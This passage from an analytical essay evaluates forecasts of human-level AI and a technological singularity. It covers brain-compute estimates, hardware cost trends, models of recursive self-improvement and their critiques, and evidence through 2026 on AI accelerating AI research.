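Memory would take longer. Schwartz put the brain's capacity at 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bytes, which would have cost about $20 trillion, roughly ten times the US national debt. The price needed to fall a millionfold. It had fallen tenfold every five years for thirty-five years, so this would take another thirty years, until about 2017. Waltz noted that disks with that capacity would be affordable well before then. If a thinking machine could work mainly from disks, his figures would put the date closer to 2012.

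Waltz thought hardware would probably be the easiest part. He expected understanding the mind and engineering the software to take until well after 2017. Only then could a machine begin learning, which might take as long as the twenty years a person needs to become a competent adult, and he expected to need more than one attempt. A date of 2037 for human-level AI, reached by adding twenty years to 2017, is therefore more optimistic than his view.

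The same issue of the journal *Daedalus* carried a far lower estimate from W. Daniel Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine. Hillis used a figure of about a billion bits for the knowledge an intelligent machine would have to store, and guessed that it would need to access its memory at about 100 billion bits a second. The Connection Machine could already reach that rate, and he admitted that the fit was "not entirely coincidence". He left out sight, hearing and movement, which he suspected were not necessary for thought. The two men were measuring different things, but a reader could have concluded from one estimate that computers were millions of times too slow to match the brain, and from the other that they were already fast enough.

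### The doubling time

Moravec plotted 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997 and found that progress had accelerated. The computing power a fixed sum could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every twelve months in the late 1990s. He credited competition in a fast-growing industry and engineers automating more and more of the design work.

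Many people in the semiconductor industry expected this progress to end. Moravec answered that they had said so before. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching three micrometres, experienced engineers warned that the limit was near, but progress then sped up. In 1996 there were similar warnings about details of 0.1 micrometres and billion-dollar factories. Moravec thought existing techniques would last another decade, after which components that worked by quantum interference would take over and progress might speed up again.

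Ray Kurzweil relied on this acceleration more heavily. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10<sup>16</sup>) calculations a second, two hundred times Moravec's figure, and predicted that a $4,000 computer (in 1999 dollars) would match it by 2019. In *The Singularity*, an Edge talk from the early 2000s, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about twenty years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) lowered the brain figure to 10<sup>16</sup> and predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach it around 2023.

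The Foresight Institute, an organisation best known for promoting nanotechnology, explained why Kurzweil and Moravec gave different figures for the computing power needed to match the brain. Kurzweil assumed that engineers would have to simulate neurons and copy the brain's circuits in fairly fine detail. Moravec assumed that the brain does many things inefficiently and that better algorithms could do them with less computing.

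Kurzweil's target was so high that he needed very fast progress to arrive at about the same date as Moravec. In his appendix, the price of 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second falls from $1,000 around 2023 to one cent around 2037, which means the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every ten months. The book doesn't seem to keep to one curve, though. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the book's main argument. In that reconstruction, $1,000 buys 10<sup>17</sup> calculations a second in the early 2030s, but at the appendix's rate it would buy that much by about 2026.

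### A worked example

Apple's first iBook, a laptop from the middle of 1999, ran at 500 MIPS and cost about $1,600. Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS is 200,000 times as fast, and reaching it takes 17.6 doublings. If computing power doubles every twelve months, a laptop at the same price reaches the target after 17.6 years, in about 2017. A doubling time of eighteen months gives about 2026, and one of twenty-four months gives about 2035. All three rates come from Moravec's history of computing, and a forecaster in 1999 could have defended any of them.

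The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the brain's computing power.

| Operations per second for a brain | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>12</sup> (Moravec, early 1970s) | 11.0 | 2010 | 2016 | 2021 |
| 10<sup>13</sup> (Moravec, 1988) | 14.3 | 2014 | 2021 | 2028 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> (Moravec, late 1990s) | 17.6 | 2017 | 2026 | 2035 |
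| 10<sup>16</sup> (Kurzweil, 2005) | 24.3 | 2024 | 2036 | 2048 |

Only two of the twelve dates, 2016 and 2017, fall between 2015 and 2020. The 2017 date depends on the exceptional pace of the late 1990s lasting for nearly two decades. The 2016 date depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power that Moravec had given up by 1988.

The date depends just as much on the price of the machine. A supercomputer that costs ten thousand times as much as a personal computer is 13.3 doublings ahead of it, so it reaches any target 13 years earlier at the fastest rate and 27 years earlier at the slowest. A forecaster who preferred an eighteen-month doubling time could still get 2018 from Moravec's late-1990s figure by choosing a machine that costs about $60,000. The late 2010s are therefore one of many possible results, and forecasters could arrive at them in several ways.

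Moravec's dates were later than his fastest rate implied. In December 2000, he wrote that personal computers had been a million times too weak in 1999 and that computing power had roughly doubled each year in the 1990s. At that rate, the twenty doublings needed to close the gap would take until about 2020, but he allowed "two or three decades". Kurzweil allowed no such margin, and his 2019 prediction required the computing power that a dollar buys to double every ten months for twenty years, starting from the 1999 laptop.

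### When the hardware arrived

Supercomputers comfortably met the forecasts. In May 2008 IBM's Roadrunner reached 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, ten times Moravec's late-1990s figure for the brain. Japan's K computer passed Kurzweil's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second in November 2011.

The price of computing power is harder to judge, because a chip's speed depends on the kind of arithmetic it does. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the usual measure, which counts calculations with 32-bit numbers on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Modern AI training mostly uses shorter, less precise numbers, which the same chips handle faster. The measure also uses each chip's theoretical peak speed and leaves out the cost of electricity and cooling.

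GPUs are a fairer test of Moravec's estimate than general-purpose processors, because he based it on detecting edges and movement across an image, which GPUs do very well. GPUs are more specialised than the computers whose instructions he counted, and he made the same distinction when he rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess and only 1,000 MIPS as a general machine. By a strict count, general-purpose processors were still far below his estimate in 2020, when $1,000 spent on AMD's Ryzen 3600 chips bought about 2.4 trillion operations a second.

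By that test, his 1988 forecast for the personal computer came true about fifteen years early. In January 2015 a home-built computer with an AMD graphics card could do more than 11 trillion 32-bit operations a second and cost about $900.

His later target of 100 trillion for $1,000 took until some point between 2022 and 2026, depending on the arithmetic and the chip:

- In September 2022 Nvidia's RTX 4090 cost $1,599 and had a listed speed of 82.6 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or about 52 trillion for $1,000. With 8-bit numbers its listed speed was over a thousand trillion, so by that measure it was well past the target.
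- In March 2025 AMD's RX 9070 XT offered about 81 trillion 32-bit operations a second for $1,000 at its list price.
- At the end of 2025 the average AI chip delivered about 88 trillion 16-bit operations a second for $1,000, according to figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. At the recent rate of improvement, the average would have passed 100 trillion in the spring of 2026.

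These prices are in recent dollars and cover the card or chip, not a whole computer. A thousand dollars bought about twice as much in 1998, and after adjusting for inflation, graphics cards reached the target with 32-bit arithmetic before 2025. Moravec correctly forecast that the hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast failed. By 2019, inflation had raised the $4,000 in his prediction to about $6,000. In late 2017 a computer with three AMD graphics cards did about 75 trillion 16-bit operations a second for just over $2,000, so $6,000 would have bought about 220 trillion, and he had predicted roughly ninety times as much. He also predicted that a $1,000 computer would do 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second by 2023, but at the end of 2025 the average AI chip was still more than a hundred times too slow for its price. Google's TPU v6e, the best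 value in Epoch AI's data, was about 44 times too slow even at Google's procurement cost, which is probably less than an outside buyer would pay.

Epoch AI estimated that the performance a dollar buys had doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. If that continues, $1,000 will buy 10<sup>16</sup> 16-bit operations a second in about 2037, about fourteen years later than Kurzweil predicted. The range of doubling times puts the date between 2035 and 2042.

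He wrongly expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. Epoch AI found that operations per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and every 2.07 years for those suited to machine learning. Neither rate is faster than the one Moravec found for the decades after World War II.

Between the 1999 laptop and the 2025 graphics card, operations per dollar doubled about every seventeen months. GPUs improved more slowly, so much of the gain came from moving the work from general-purpose processors to GPUs. Moravec's date held up partly because of this move, which he had not described. He had expected quantum components to keep up the pace.

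### How much computing does a brain do?

Researchers still disagree about how much computing power the brain has, so whether $1,000 now buys that much depends on which estimate is used. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published figures from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) a second. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 1.7 years, it would reach the highest figure about ninety years after the lowest.

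Some of that spread arose because people were estimating different things. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, which means reproducing its workings in detail. They gave 10<sup>18</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop thought most plausible. Moravec estimated only what a machine would need to do the same jobs as a brain.

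In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) took up Moravec's question for Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. One models the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Another, Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate. A third uses the brain's energy consumption and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. He concluded that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second was plausibly enough and that 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not enough, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that matching the brain's abilities requires more than 10<sup>21</sup>. Moravec's figures from 1988 onwards and both of Kurzweil's fall within the plausible range.

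Carlsmith gave less weight to scaling up from the retina than to modelling the brain's mechanisms, because he was unsure how much computing it would take to reproduce everything the retina does and because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest a higher figure than Moravec's, though Carlsmith thought this was weak evidence.

The answer also depends on how much of a neuron's behaviour matters. Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to calculate when each of 100 billion neurons fires. If a neuron is as simple as the units in an artificial neural network, the total is about 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. Eugene Izhikevich's simplified model of a firing neuron raises it to 10<sup>15</sup>, and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the electrical currents across a cell's membrane, raise it to 10<sup>17</sup>.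 Using a neural network that researchers trained in 2020 to imitate a very detailed neuron model would raise it to 10<sup>21</sup>. Carlsmith's best guess was that even the Hodgkin-Huxley equations include more detail than necessary, but he found no consensus among neuroscientists.

These differences shift the estimated date by decades. By 2015, $1,000 bought 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. If the performance a dollar buys keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 10<sup>15</sup> in about 2032 and 10<sup>17</sup> in about 2043. Within the range Carlsmith found plausible, a $1,000 computer may have matched the brain more than a decade ago, or may not do so until the 2040s.

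All these figures are for running a finished program, and training one takes far more computing. Carlsmith cited an image-recognition network whose training took about a billion times as much computing as classifying one picture. Moravec partly foresaw this, suggesting in 1998 that manufacturers might train robots' programs on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the computers inside the robots, then copy the results into every machine. His date for a $1,000 "brain" covers only the computer inside the robot.

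## How did self-improvement and extra effort bring the date forward?

The growth of computing power can be used to estimate when hardware will be available, but that doesn't date a singularity. Yudkowsky and Goertzel each added an argument that made the singularity seem close. In 1996, Yudkowsky argued that once machines did the research, each improvement would come sooner than the last, so a singularity would follow human-level AI within a few years. In 2006, Goertzel argued that the date depended mostly on how hard people tried.

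### Yudkowsky's shrinking doublings

Vinge had already suggested that superhuman minds would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", and Yudkowsky added numbers to this idea. He took the observation that computing speed doubles every two years to mean that it doubles with every two years of engineers' work. If the engineers are programs running on the computers they design, then once speed has doubled, they do two years of work in one calendar year. Speed then doubles again, and the next two years of work take six months.

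The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. This endless series adds up to four years, when computing speed becomes infinite. Counting back four years from Yudkowsky's date of 2021 puts human-level AI in 2017. He based that earlier date on hardware parity, when computers match the brain's speed. If speed doubles every two years, it doubles 10.5 times between 1996 and 2017, so he must have assumed that the brain was about 1,450 times as fast as the computer he started from.

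The wording leaves some doubt about which event Yudkowsky was dating. In the passage that Papworth quotes, the figures for computers and the brain "match in: 2021". Read literally, that makes 2021 the year of hardware parity and puts the singularity in 2025. The usual reading puts the singularity itself in 2021, four years earlier. He soon changed his forecast anyway. In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, Yudkowsky (2001) still began by asking what happens when AIs do the research, but by then his best guess was 2008.

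The figure of four years also depends on the simplifying assumption that the researchers speed up only at the end of each doubling. If they speed up continuously, the total is 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) describes a similar model. It assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed, because improvements in algorithms, chip layouts and circuits compound one another. If a fixed number of people do the research alone, knowledge grows steadily and speed follows an ordinary Moore's Law. If computers do all of it, speed becomes infinite at a definite time. Moravec thought the most realistic case was a mixture, in which people keep working at a steady pace and computers gradually overtake them. That also ends in a singularity, but the curve looks like normal exponential growth for a long time beforehand,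 so a forecaster can't tell from decades of steady doublings alone whether a singularity is coming.

### What if each doubling is harder than the last?

Robin Hanson, who later became an economist, replied to Yudkowsky on the Extropians list in November 1996. He objected that computing power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computing power would double every two subjective years, meaning years as the sped-up researchers experience them. Another member, Eugene Leitl, denied that computing power was still doubling every two calendar years. He thought computers were already reaching saturation, with memory speeds hardly rising. Later hardware progress contradicted Leitl, but Hanson's objections are harder to answer.

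Yudkowsky's model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one instead takes *r* times as much work as the one before, the first takes two years, the second takes 2 × (*r*/2) years because the researchers are twice as fast, the third takes 2 × (*r*/2)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. If *r* is less than 2, the series adds up to 4/(2 − *r*) years, which is eight years at *r* = 1.5. At *r* = 2 the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and there is no singularity. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the researchers keep getting faster.

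The best-known evidence on whether *r* is above or below 2 comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They divided the research spending of semiconductor firms by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose eighteenfold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Each doubling therefore took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

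That increase doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's model. There were about 21.5 doublings in those 43 years, so an eighteenfold increase works out to only about 14% per doubling. With *r* at 1.14, the total rises from 4 years to 4.7. Bloom and colleagues also measured the research in other ways. Their narrowest measure for the whole industry rose eightfold, which makes *r* about 1.10, and counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold rise, which makes it 1.31.

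| Value of *r* | Where it comes from | Years from human-level AI to singularity | Date, starting from 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yudkowsky's assumption | 4 | 2021 |
| 1.14 | Bloom and colleagues, main estimate | 4.7 | 2022 |
| 1.31 | Bloom and colleagues, Intel only | 5.8 | 2023 |
| 1.5 | Illustration | 8 | 2025 |
| 1.9 | Illustration | 40 | 2057 |
| 2 | Illustration | No singularity | Never |

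The exact figure is uncertain because chip companies also work on things other than packing in more transistors, and some of the extra research may have had other aims. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy accepts this but doubts that it changes much. For research to have been as productive as ever, the share devoted to transistor density would have had to fall from all of it in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. If the share did fall somewhat, the true *r* is even lower, which supports Yudkowsky's argument.

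A more serious problem is that chips are an unusually favourable case. Economists often describe research with an equation that *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) sets out:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup> × *I*<sup>*λ*</sup>

Here *A* is the level of the technology, *I* is the amount of research and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how quickly further progress gets harder, and *λ* measures how much extra research at any one time adds to progress. If the researchers are machines whose speed is *A*, then *I* grows in proportion to *A*, and progress accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *β*. Yudkowsky's model assumes *λ* = 1, so *r* is 2<sup>*β*</sup> and the threshold *r* = 2 corresponds to *β* = 1.

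Bloom and colleagues put *β* at 0.2 for Moore's Law (the lowest of their positive estimates), 3.4 for the productivity of the whole American economy, and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. A *β* of 3.4 means that each doubling takes more than ten times as much work as the last. The feedback is explosive if improving machine intelligence is like improving chips, but it dies out if it is like improving the economy as a whole.

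Moravec had tested his own model similarly. He weakened the link between knowledge and computing speed and found the singularity surprisingly hard to eliminate. It still occurred when speed grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when speed grew in direct proportion to it. He found the cases in between too hard to analyse. The mathematics in Kurzweil's appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* covers these cases, showing that knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date if its growth is proportional to any power of knowledge above 1. Kurzweil doubted that this would happen, because matter and energy are apparently finite. He expected very fast growth that never becomes infinite.

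### Factories, experiments and other delays

Faster thinking doesn't get a factory built faster. The research spending in Bloom's figures also pays for equipment and materials, and a program that thinks a thousand times as fast as an engineer still has to wait for a chip to be made. Yudkowsky's 1996 model doesn't include these delays.

Yudkowsky dealt with this when he returned to the model twelve years later in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He imagined an economy of uploaded people running on chips that the economy itself makes. He assumed that robotics would improve at the same pace as the chips, so that the researchers would have hands and sensors as fast as their minds. If hands and sensors were the limiting factor, he said, the model should use their rate of progress instead. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and offered it only to show what strong feedback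 does to a growth curve.

In the essay, Yudkowsky distinguished engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. People often told him that Moore's Law was already self-reinforcing because chip designers used computers. He asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old machines, or received machines from ten years in the future. He guessed that a doubling might take seventeen or nineteen months instead of eighteen. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, machines six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast. One commenter objected that nobody could design new chips without recent computers to simulate them. Yudkowsky thought that Intel could get by with clusters of older machines, but admitted that he didn't know the industry from the inside.

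In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. With such a limit, Yudkowsky's model no longer reaches infinity. If a tenth of each two-year doubling is factory time that nothing can shorten, a doubling takes at least 2.4 months, however fast the researchers become.

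But a doubling every 2.4 months makes computers 32 times as fast every year. After human-level AI, a thousandfold gain would take 5.6 years, compared with 4 in the original model and 20 at the ordinary rate. If half of each doubling time is fixed, the same gain takes about 12 years. Such delays rule out a literal singularity, which Vinge never required, but change could still be fast enough to fit his definition. The results depend heavily on the size of the fixed share, which nobody in the 1990s had measured.

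A temporary halt in chip progress would cause less delay if machines were already doing the research. Yudkowsky considered the case in which chips stop improving until researchers have put in another ten years of work. Researchers running at 32 times human speed would finish that work in less than four months, while a halt that came before machines took over the research would last the full ten years.

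### Felten's chess and Thorstad's fishing pond

The computer scientist Edward Felten, writing for Princeton's CITP blog in 2018, questioned Good's claim that self-improvement would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion. He pointed out that the hardware and algorithms behind chess programs both improved exponentially for more than thirty years, yet the programs' ratings rose in a straight line. If designing machines is like playing chess, making a machine much more intelligent makes it only slightly better at designing its successor, and intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. Felten didn't claim to know that machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible and thought the burden of proof lay with the people predicting an explosion.

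His example depends heavily on the scale. Chess ratings are built so that a lead of 100 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 64% at any level, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each additional 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A straight line in ratings is therefore an exponential curve in the odds of winning, and it isn't obvious which is the better guide to skill at designing machines. Yudkowsky's original model partly avoids the problem because it needs only faster researchers, not cleverer ones. In 2008 he considered this the model's main weakness as a picture of the singularity, because he thought better minds were the difficult and interesting part.

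Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. He cited the eighteenfold figure for Moore's Law and the decline in new drug approvals per billion dollars of research, from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He argued that the difficulty comes from the problems that remain, so handing the research to machines doesn't help. Even a small decline in productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

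Thorstad is right that the decline compounds, but so does the researchers' speed. With *r* at 1.14, a doubling takes about four times as much work after ten doublings, but the researchers are 1,024 times as fast. Harder ideas stop the acceleration only if the difficulty grows faster than the speed. Moore's Law, his leading example, has the mildest diminishing returns of any technology for which Bloom and colleagues found them. The drug figures would be better evidence for him if there were some reason to think that designing minds resembles designing drugs.

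Thorstad's warning about extrapolation is harder to dismiss. A well-known model from 1960 fitted world population growth to the same kind of curve as Yudkowsky's and predicted an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and projections made in 2019 had the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad thinks that predicting sustained growth of this kind requires very strong evidence, and Yudkowsky's 1996 argument had almost none beyond the record of Moore's Law.

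In the best reply, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought considered what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed the same. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or better ones, without new factories. Forethought estimated that the efficiency of language models had been doubling about every six months. At that rate, *r* would reach 2 only if research effort had also been doubling every six months, or quadrupling every year. Forethought concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, so the feedback would be strong enough for progress to accelerate.

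This is much better evidence than Yudkowsky had, but the efficiency estimates are rough. One analysis put the doubling time for training efficiency at anywhere from 5 to 14 months. Experiments need computing power as well as thought, and training a new model can take months. Forethought treated both as serious obstacles, but answered that better algorithms would also let experiments and training runs use less computing power and finish sooner. That is plausible for a while, but it would fail if researchers used every saving to train bigger models, as they often have.

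Yudkowsky had assumed an answer to the same question in 1996, but he later came to regard it as the central issue. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence, the most striking of it from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of the company's models after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast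 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

A sevenfold acceleration fits Yudkowsky's model, but there are more ordinary explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed a problem, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used computing power it already had. That would produce a sudden burst of progress without self-improvement, and gw reasonably called it the hypothesis to beat.

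The shape of the curve doesn't show whether runaway feedback is under way. Such feedback should make the line keep getting steeper, but METR's researchers fitted two straight lines with a single bend between them. Less than a year of data after the bend is too little to distinguish a one-off jump from the start of a continuing acceleration.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad indexes of AI capability had stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss had not. In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesized that this was because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, an important later stage of training in which models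 learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

That later stage may have caused an earlier acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. A new training method can speed up progress even if AI did none of the research.

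Google provides the clearest evidence about research itself, though people at the company have described it differently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI was by then writing most of its production code. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

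The same week, however, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told a round-table discussion that AI development at Google was accelerating and that its models had begun helping to build their successors, according to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026). In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, went further and said self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Google had released four of them in five weeks. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process ran without people.

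These statements conflict less than they seem to. "Recursive self-improvement" can mean almost anything from a little help to full automation. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term even for cases where people still do nearly all the work. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster growth in ability. Kavukcuoglu was speaking six weeks after the report, about models that came out after it, so something may have changed. But the report deserves more weight until Google publishes new figures, because it is based on measurements, unlike the interviews.

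Google's engineers in October were still using the machines, and the research was not yet running on them, in the terms of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. Human review was part of the process that couldn't speed up. His 1996 model applies only after machines can replace the researchers, so slow progress before then doesn't refute it. The slow progress does show that the 2017 starting date was wrong, which is why the forecast for 2021 failed, whatever the true value of *r*.

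### Goertzel's case for trying harder

Goertzel thought the arrival of a singularity depended more on how much work people did than on how many years passed. In his view, forecasts of several decades mostly reflected how little work people were doing, and ten years would be enough "if we really tried". His argument doesn't require machines to do any research.

Goertzel used the story of George Dantzig, a graduate student at Berkeley, to argue that a reputation for difficulty can hold people back. In 1939 Dantzig arrived late to a statistics class, copied two problems from the blackboard and took them for homework. They seemed a little harder than usual, but he handed in solutions some days later, not knowing that they were unsolved problems in statistics. Goertzel thought that if researchers stopped seeing human-level AI as a distant dream and treated it as an ordinary assignment, they might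 finish much sooner.

The other example was the Manhattan Project, which shows that money and urgency can bring a date forward. The United States spent roughly two billion dollars and employed more than a hundred thousand people to build the atomic bomb in about three years. Without the war, the same work might have taken decades.

The Dantzig story is weak evidence. People tell it because he succeeded, and they don't tell stories about students who mistook an open problem for homework and failed to solve it. His problems were also small enough for one person to solve in a few days, and Goertzel needed to show that human-level AI was the same kind of problem.

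The Manhattan Project is a better comparison, but physicists had discovered fission in 1938 and had good theoretical reasons to expect that a bomb would work. Much of the remaining work was engineering, which more money can speed up. In 2006 nobody had a comparable theory of intelligence. The project also pursued several ways of producing bomb material at once in case some failed, whereas Goertzel was asking for support for his own design.

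Extra researchers don't shorten a project in proportion, either. The equation for research accounts for this with *λ*. If *λ* is 1, four times the effort turns forty years of work into ten. Bloom and colleagues also tried a value of 3/4, to allow for people duplicating one another's work, and the same speedup then takes more than six times the effort. Some work can't be divided up at all, and Yudkowsky observed that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

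Still, the history of chips supports Goertzel's basic point. If each doubling had become 14% harder and the industry had kept its research at the 1971 level, it would have managed only about ten doublings by 2014 instead of more than twenty. The chips of 2014 would have been about as dense as those of the early 1990s, so the extra effort brought better chips forward by more than twenty years. This is easy to miss because the effort kept the pace steady rather than speeding it up.

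Machine learning followed the same pattern for a time, with more researchers needed just to maintain the same rate of progress. Clancy describes a 2020 thesis in which Tamay Besiroglu found that the number of computer vision researchers had grown about tenfold without any visible increase in the rate of progress.

### The money came, but for neural networks

The large effort that Goertzel wanted eventually happened. DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, both made human-level AI their explicit goal, so the change of attitude he drew from the Dantzig story happened too. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and by the mid-2020s several technology companies were each spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, far more than the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project.

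The money went mainly to neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of millions or billions of connections. Very little went to the kind of system Goertzel was building. His design, Novamente, combined logical reasoning under uncertainty with programs that evolved by trial and error, and he doubted that neural networks were the best route to human-level AI. He was right that a large effort would speed up progress, but he misjudged where it should go. Nobody has tested whether Novamente would have worked with a hundredth of the funding.

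He also seems to have misjudged what the money would buy. He asked for programmers, but the companies spent enormous sums on computers. Forethought describes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as basically a scaled-up version of GPT-2. It could hold a conversation and write working code, whereas GPT-2 largely produced nonsense. A larger budget buys computing power sooner than waiting for prices to fall. Spending a thousand times as much has the same effect as about ten halvings in price, which would take twenty years if prices halve every two years. Moravec had doubted that anyone would devote a supercomputer to a single artificial human, but the companies could train a model once and then run copies of it for millions of customers.

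It is hard to say when Goertzel's ten years should begin, because his forecast depends on people "really trying" and does not define trying. Without a definition, he can always move the start. If the ten years began in 2006, as his own countdown implied, they ended in 2016 without a singularity or much of an effort. If they began with OpenAI in December 2015, they ended in December 2025, again without a singularity. If they began with Microsoft's investment, they end in 2029, which has not arrived.

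## What had AI achieved by 2020, and by the end of 2026?

By 2020 nobody had built human-level AI and nothing like a singularity had begun, so every forecast of either event by that year had failed. December 2026 is harder to judge. AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and people who chat with it by text for a few minutes often can't tell that it is a machine. But it still fails at things most people find easy, and people disagree about whether a singularity is under way.

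Specific, dated predictions leave less room for argument than loose forecasts such as Goertzel's ten years of "really trying". Two long lists of such predictions reach to about 2020: a timeline that BT published in 2005, and the predictions for 2019 in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

### BT's timeline

*2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005) listed hundreds of developments and gave most of them a date range of five or ten years. Pearson, the futurologist who told journalists to expect superhuman computers by 2020, was more careful in the timeline. He and Neild wrote, "We are just saying they are possible," and asked readers to debate whether each entry was likely and whether its date was too soon or too late.

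Read strictly, this caveat makes the entries impossible to refute, because something possible may still not happen. But a range as narrow as 2013 to 2017 tells a reader very little unless the event is fairly likely to happen in those years. So it seems fair to score the dates, as long as nobody treats a miss as a broken promise.

The timeline ends with a list of "wild cards", events that could happen at almost any time, each with an earliest date. The list gives 2015 as the earliest date for computers that think like humans, and it also includes a megavolcano and the hostile arrival of aliens. In 2006, Pearson gave the press the same date, 2015. The earliest possible date seems to have become an expected one by the time it reached the newspapers, which may explain why his interviews were so hard to reconcile with his work for BT.

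About fifty entries under artificial intelligence and artificial life had deadlines by 2020, including smart jelly babies and an AI football manager. The table lists the entries closest to human-level AI, plus one on cars and one on supercomputers. These are some of the boldest on the list, so a random sample would probably be more accurate. Each deadline is the last year of the forecast range, and lateness is measured from that year.

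| Entry | Range | At the deadline | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that 95% of people can't tell from humans | 2006 to 2010 | Missed | About 15 years late for short text chats; nobody has tested the 95% |
| Supercomputer faster than one exaflop | 2011 to 2015 | Missed | 7 years late |
| AI gains a degree | 2013 to 2017 | Missed | No degree; the ability to pass exams came about 6 years late |
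| Most software written by machine | 2013 to 2017 | Missed | About 9 years late at Google; unclear for the world |
| AI teachers get better results than most human teachers | 2013 to 2017 | Missed | Not shown |
| Machine knowledge exceeds human knowledge | 2016 to 2020 | Too vague | Too vague |
| AI member of parliament | 2016 to 2020 | Missed | Not yet |
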